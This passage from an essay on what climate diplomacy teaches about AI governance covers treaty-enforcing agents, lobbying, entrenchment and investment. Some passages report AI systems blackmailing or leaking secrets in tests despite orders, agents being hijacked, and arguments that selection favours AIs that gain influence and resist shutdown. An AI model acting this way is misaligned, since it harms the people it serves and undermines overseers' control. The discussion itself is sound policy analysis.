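The best reply to the comparison with climate is that negotiators had forecasts, simulators and satellites, but nobody could offer them a promise that a later government would be unable to break. The failure of the talks is therefore not evidence that such a promise would fail.

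In theory, it could solve the free-riding problem among the ten identical countries. Each could sign a contract binding its agents to make the cut only if all ten countries signed. Signing would so carry no risk, and each country would gain $5 billion if the contract took effect.

But suppose one country refuses. The other nine could each still gain $4 billion by writing a new contract without it, and the country that refused would gain $9 billion. That country should sign only if it believes the other nine would rather give up $36 billion between them than go ahead without it. AI that made bargaining quick and easy would make this harder to believe, unless the nine had bound themselves not to write a new contract.

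Binding commitments can protect countries from one another's cheating and guarantee a payment once they agree on it, but they don't make a deal worthwhile for a country that would lose from it. The coal seller would refuse even a perfectly enforceable contract unless the others paid it.

Governments would also have to agree to be bound. The US senators who voted against any treaty like Kyoto would probably not have preferred one that an AI system enforced. Governments have a reason to promise less if they cannot withdraw later. Timing matters too, because a country that does not yet know what it stands to lose might accept a commitment that it would refuse once it knew.

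The treaty would also need strict rules on leaving. Canada left Kyoto legally, so an agent that followed the treaty would have allowed it to leave. A government could also give forbidden work to people, or to agents outside the scheme. *Treaty-Following AI* recognises the second loophole. The paper covers only agents that governments use, but companies burn much of the world's coal. The method would suit a treaty on AI better, because that treaty would regulate AI agents themselves.

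Finally, the agents would have to be reliable and secure. The article describes tests in which leading AI models used blackmail or leaked secrets, often despite direct orders not to, and warns that attackers could hijack agents. Forethought writes that the kind of security high-stakes negotiation needs "isn't possible today", and expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

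Countries would also have to agree on who builds the system. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept an AI enforcement system built by a company from the other country. Countries might come to trust a jointly built system as they did the RAINS model, but it would control far more than that model of acid rain did.

### Cartels and lobbies

Tools that help countries cooperate would also help groups that want to prevent an agreement. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plan coups.

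Companies have already used software in a similar way. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software collected private data from competing landlords and recommended rents to them. The landlords all gave their data to RealPage, so they did not have to share it directly with one another. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted limits on how it uses such data.

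In climate politics, OPEC would be an obvious user. Its members agree on limits to oil production and often exceed them, so a confidential auditor could help them catch one another. That might help the climate, because a stronger cartel would raise the price of oil and people would burn less. But the exporters could also use the tools to plan how to block a climate text, and coal and car companies could use them to run a more effective version of the Global Climate Coalition.

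80,000 Hours expects AI coordination tools to do more good than harm, partly because it thinks few people are truly malicious. That is not very reassuring in climate policy, because the owner of a coal plant can lobby against a climate law without malice, simply to protect an investment.

A better reason for hope is that easier coordination might help large, scattered groups more than small, wealthy ones, which can already organise. Krier imagines the AI agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly to bargain with a polluting factory. If AI agents collected $10 each from 100 million people who wanted a climate law, they would raise $1 billion, more than all sides spent lobbying over the Waxman–Markey bill.

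Each of those people could still keep their $10 and hope that the others paid. The companies might also have better agents, and Project Deal suggests that people with weaker ones might not notice. People not yet born have no money to bargain with and cannot instruct an agent.

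## Whether AI agents would become entrenched as fossil fuels did

Coal became hard to restrict because railways, power stations and public budgets came to depend on it. Companies and governments could similarly come to depend on the work of AI agents, and investors have already put huge sums into the data centres that run them. Unlike coal, agents might also hold money and defend their own position.

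### Who would lose from a limit on agents

Suppose a company pays 100 clerks a total of $6 million a year and replaces them with AI agents that cost $1 million a year. If the government banned the agents a month later, the company could rehire the clerks, and the ban would cost it $5 million a year in savings. If the ban came ten years later, the clerks would have retired or changed jobs, nobody would have trained replacements, and the company's suppliers would expect to deal with agents. The ban would then cost the company much more, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

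Governments could come to depend on agents for revenue as well as for office work. If agents replaced a lot of paid work, income tax would bring in less and taxes on AI profits would matter more. A government that relied on those taxes would have the same reason to resist limits on agents as oil-dependent Iraq has to resist a strict climate treaty.

The possibility that AI agents will have their own resources is more speculative. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article, proposes legal entities called A-corps for AI agents. An agent that controlled money through an A-corp could in principle pay lobbyists itself. So far, the money in AI politics has come from people and companies.

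### Arguments that the dependence would deepen

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies have always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which is a large part of why they serve people's interests. As AI takes over these roles, that need fades. The researchers describe this happening in the economy, culture and the state, and argue that changes in each can speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that earn their money from AI would spend some of it to get favourable laws.

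*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress could stall, but the objection looks weaker after a year in which AI progress sped up. *How to Count AIs* raises the more practical objection that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) doubts that voting would remain effective, because people who lose economic leverage also lose political influence, while the owners of AI gain it.

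*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for institutions to protect people from an AI that does not care about them. The AI's loss from doing without humans, plus its loss from fighting them, must exceed the share of resources that humans need. If humans need 20 units, and the AI would lose 15 by doing without them and 10 by fighting them, it does better to leave them their share. If its loss from doing without them falls to 5, the total falls to 15 and the protection fails. The condition doesn't apply to an AI that cares about people, so the result depends on how well developers can align their systems.

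Entrenchment requires much less than a loss of human control. Fossil fuels became entrenched while people were fully in charge of them, because enough people stood to lose from giving them up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the means to take them back, so dependence does not always lead to disempowerment, but AI agents could still become entrenched as fossil fuels did.

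In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a different reason to expect growing dependence on AI. He argues that AI systems differ from one another and developers copy the ones that succeed, while companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will beat those that hand over fewer. Over time, this favours systems that are good at gaining influence and hard to switch off, even if nobody wanted those traits.

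Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that the selection of AI systems looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich grant that AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous.

The reply is convincing for traits that buyers can see but weaker for hidden ones. In Project Deal, the Anthropic employees represented by weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. An agent can also become entrenched without selfish motives if its maker designs it to be expensive for customers to leave, as software companies have done with their products for decades.

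### The investment boom

By late 2026 investors had far more at stake in AI than most firms that use it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how building data centres had affected the American economy.

| | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Yearly spending on data centres and their equipment | About 2.5% |
| Part of that spending above its 2015–2022 trend | 1.3% |
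| Imported part of the extra spending | About 1% |
| Resulting rise in GDP | 0.3% |
| Rise in GDP including the stock market boom | 0.6% |

The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. If the boom ended and stock market gains disappeared, the model suggests that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would hurt but would not be a recession. Shareholders face a greater risk because just seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

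The financial stakes in AI are growing quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the American buildout will require $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share of the economy than the canal, railway or highway booms took. Five big technology companies are on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time exceeds the cash their operations bring in. They are therefore turning to leases, private lenders and bonds backed by data centres, so more people will own assets that could lose value if AI were limited.

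An AI campus loses its value much faster than a coal plant does. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment. If the equipment is worthless after five years and the rest wears out evenly over 30, the campus will be worth about $2.2 billion after five years, or 26% of what it cost. A coal plant with a 40-year life would still have almost 90% of its value by then. A government that limited new chips would therefore face a shrinking group of owners. But the loans may outlast the chips, and the owners would then need new equipment to earn the money to repay them.

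Most businesses do not yet depend on AI. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), with data mostly up to June, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity were still small. AI companies do depend on it, since AI now writes most of their code. Fossil fuels, by contrast, already supplied most of the world's energy when the climate talks began.

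### Money in American politics

The AI industry began spending heavily on politics within a few years of its first popular product. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent another $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. At that rate, the four companies would spend about $54 million a year, though not all of their lobbying concerned AI. All sides together spent an average of about $120 million a year lobbying on climate between 2000 and 2016.

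Election spending was larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections, and compares the industry to "Big Oil".

Unlike the oil industry in the 1990s, the AI industry paid for both sides of the argument. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

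The spending achieved little. The two networks' biggest fight was over the congressional candidate Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in November's closest races also lost. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge quoted observers who thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

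On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Resources, a magazine about energy and environmental policy, contrasts data centres with coal mines, which usually have local support because they pay wages and royalties. It cites a report that local opposition had halted or delayed about $156 billion of data centre investment. It advises developers to offer local benefits and suggests that the government invest part of the tax on AI profits in a permanent fund for citizens, as Alaska and Norway have done with oil money. Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for such a fund. It would compensate people who lose their jobs, but it would also give every citizen a reason to want AI profits to keep growing.

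### Companies that ask for limits

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a law on the most advanced AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rests it on five principles, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new model or using it internally
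- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a release or a training run
- independent evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build the next
- limits on how fast the whole industry advances.

OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on superintelligence the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. But David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Congress had passed no law in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown. Democrats take control of both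 houses in January, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects Trump to veto anything they pass.

On a charitable reading, the companies face the same problem as the ten identical countries. Each would accept going slower if all the others did, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Amodei makes this argument and warns that a single company refusing to slow down with the rest would be enough to endanger everyone. Anthropic has already accepted some of the disadvantage of slowing down by delaying the training of its next model from November to January.

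Sacks thinks the companies want protection from competitors. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million would spend half. How much this matters depends on which models a law covers. Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, which few start-ups can afford to train, whereas Sacks worries about small custom models businesses build for themselves. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

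Both readings can be true. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it expected to do well in the market for substitutes, and the ozone treaty still worked. The companies' behaviour is also mixed. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits but is also among the biggest donors to the network that campaigns for light regulation. He may see no conflict, since he could want one strict national rule and no state rules.

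On either reading, we don't know whether the companies would accept limits on agents already in use. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but his plan would slow the arrival of stronger models. An oil company could similarly accept slower exploration but still fight limits on selling oil.

### Where AI differs from fossil fuels

*Notes from the other existential risk*, the climate campaigner's essay, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI companies and "a dozen or two states that matter". Each party has less incentive to free-ride when there are fewer of them. If the world had two identical countries instead of ten, a cut that cost one country $5 billion would also save it $5 billion in damage, so it would lose nothing by acting alone. But a climate deal that leaves out a few countries still prevents most of the warming it was meant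 to prevent, whereas an AI deal that leaves out one reckless developer might prevent nothing.

Concentrated hardware makes AI easier to monitor, at least at the training stage. A 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households and is hard to hide. But Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) notes that capabilities spread easily once they exist as code, so a government that controls the chips may still be unable to recall a model that people have copied.

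AI also changes much faster than energy does. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that in only four years AI models went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. Agents could therefore become entrenched within one or two election cycles. The treaty's forecasts and definitions would also go out of date sooner. But politicians who acted would be more likely to see the results while still in office.

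The harms may also come sooner, which would remove the dispute in climate economics over how much to discount future damage. At Stern's discount rate, $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth 53 times as much today as it is at Nordhaus's. If the damage comes in five years, it is worth $933 billion at Stern's rate and $765 billion at Nordhaus's, so the two would recommend similar spending. They would still need to know how likely the damage was, and sudden harm leaves little time to find out. In the threshold games, groups that received a precise warning halfway through mostly failed to catch up.

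*Notes from the other existential risk* doubts that a frightening accident would bring governments together, as some people expect, because floods and hurricanes did not produce climate action in proportion to the damage. It describes a similar pattern after a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many took the incident as a warning about autonomous systems, others answered that it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and news coverage turned to other subjects. The ozone hole alarmed the public and a treaty followed within about two years, but it is only a partial counterexample because substitutes for CFCs were attainable.

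Strategic rivalry makes agreement harder. Building advanced AI while others hold back might give a country a military advantage, whereas burning coal while others cut back gains it some trade. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* concludes that China and the United States may be less willing to limit AI than emissions, partly because many Americans fear giving Chinese firms a "leg up". American opponents of Kyoto raised a similar objection about Chinese industry. The two governments have still agreed on some points, and Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

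The last difference, and the one that bears most directly on AI coordination tools, is that an AI agent might run the forecasts, mediation and inspections for a treaty that restricts AI agents, whereas a coal plant could not alter the output of C-ROADS or edit a satellite image. Even if the agents had no goals of their own, the companies that sell them would have an interest in the result. Governments could pay for a tool jointly, as they did with RAINS, or use several independent ones, but independence is harder to achieve when so few companies can build the most capable systems. If the agents proved reliable, they could make a treaty easier to enforce than any climate treaty has been.

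### Writers who compare the two fields

People who have compared climate and AI mostly agree that the problems are alike, but they disagree about which parts of climate policy to copy. Pearls and Irritations calls the Paris Agreement a useful model because it is flexible and built on voluntary commitments. A researcher in climate governance, writing for AI safety readers, thinks Paris failed partly because countries could leave it without penalty, and prefers the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. Harvard International Review praises Paris for bringing in nearly every country but criticises it for letting them promise little.

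The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws instead on the EU's carbon market, where covered emissions fell 47% while a cap and tradable permits were in place. That market operates within a union that has courts and shared laws, and no similar institutions bind the United States and China.

The writers also differ on thresholds. The climate governance researcher wants measurable levels of AI capability that would block a model's release, arguing that clear scientific indicators made the ozone treaty work. *Notes from the other existential risk* raises the concern that debates about when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive are creating another imaginary cliff edge like the 1.5°C limit. The ozone treaty only partly supports the researcher's argument, because governments signed it before scientists had explained the ozone hole.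 But a rule for releasing models needs some cut-off, even if the danger rises gradually.

The same researcher argues for precaution because the next generation of AI can't be predicted, and thinks the window for action may last only years. Resources calls AI "climate change on steroids" and agrees that the danger is near. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* draws almost the opposite lesson from the same history, that change comes from patiently building organisations and relationships with people in power. Climate policy offers examples for both views, since Germany's solar supporters took decades to build their influence, while China built most of its coal plants in about the same time.
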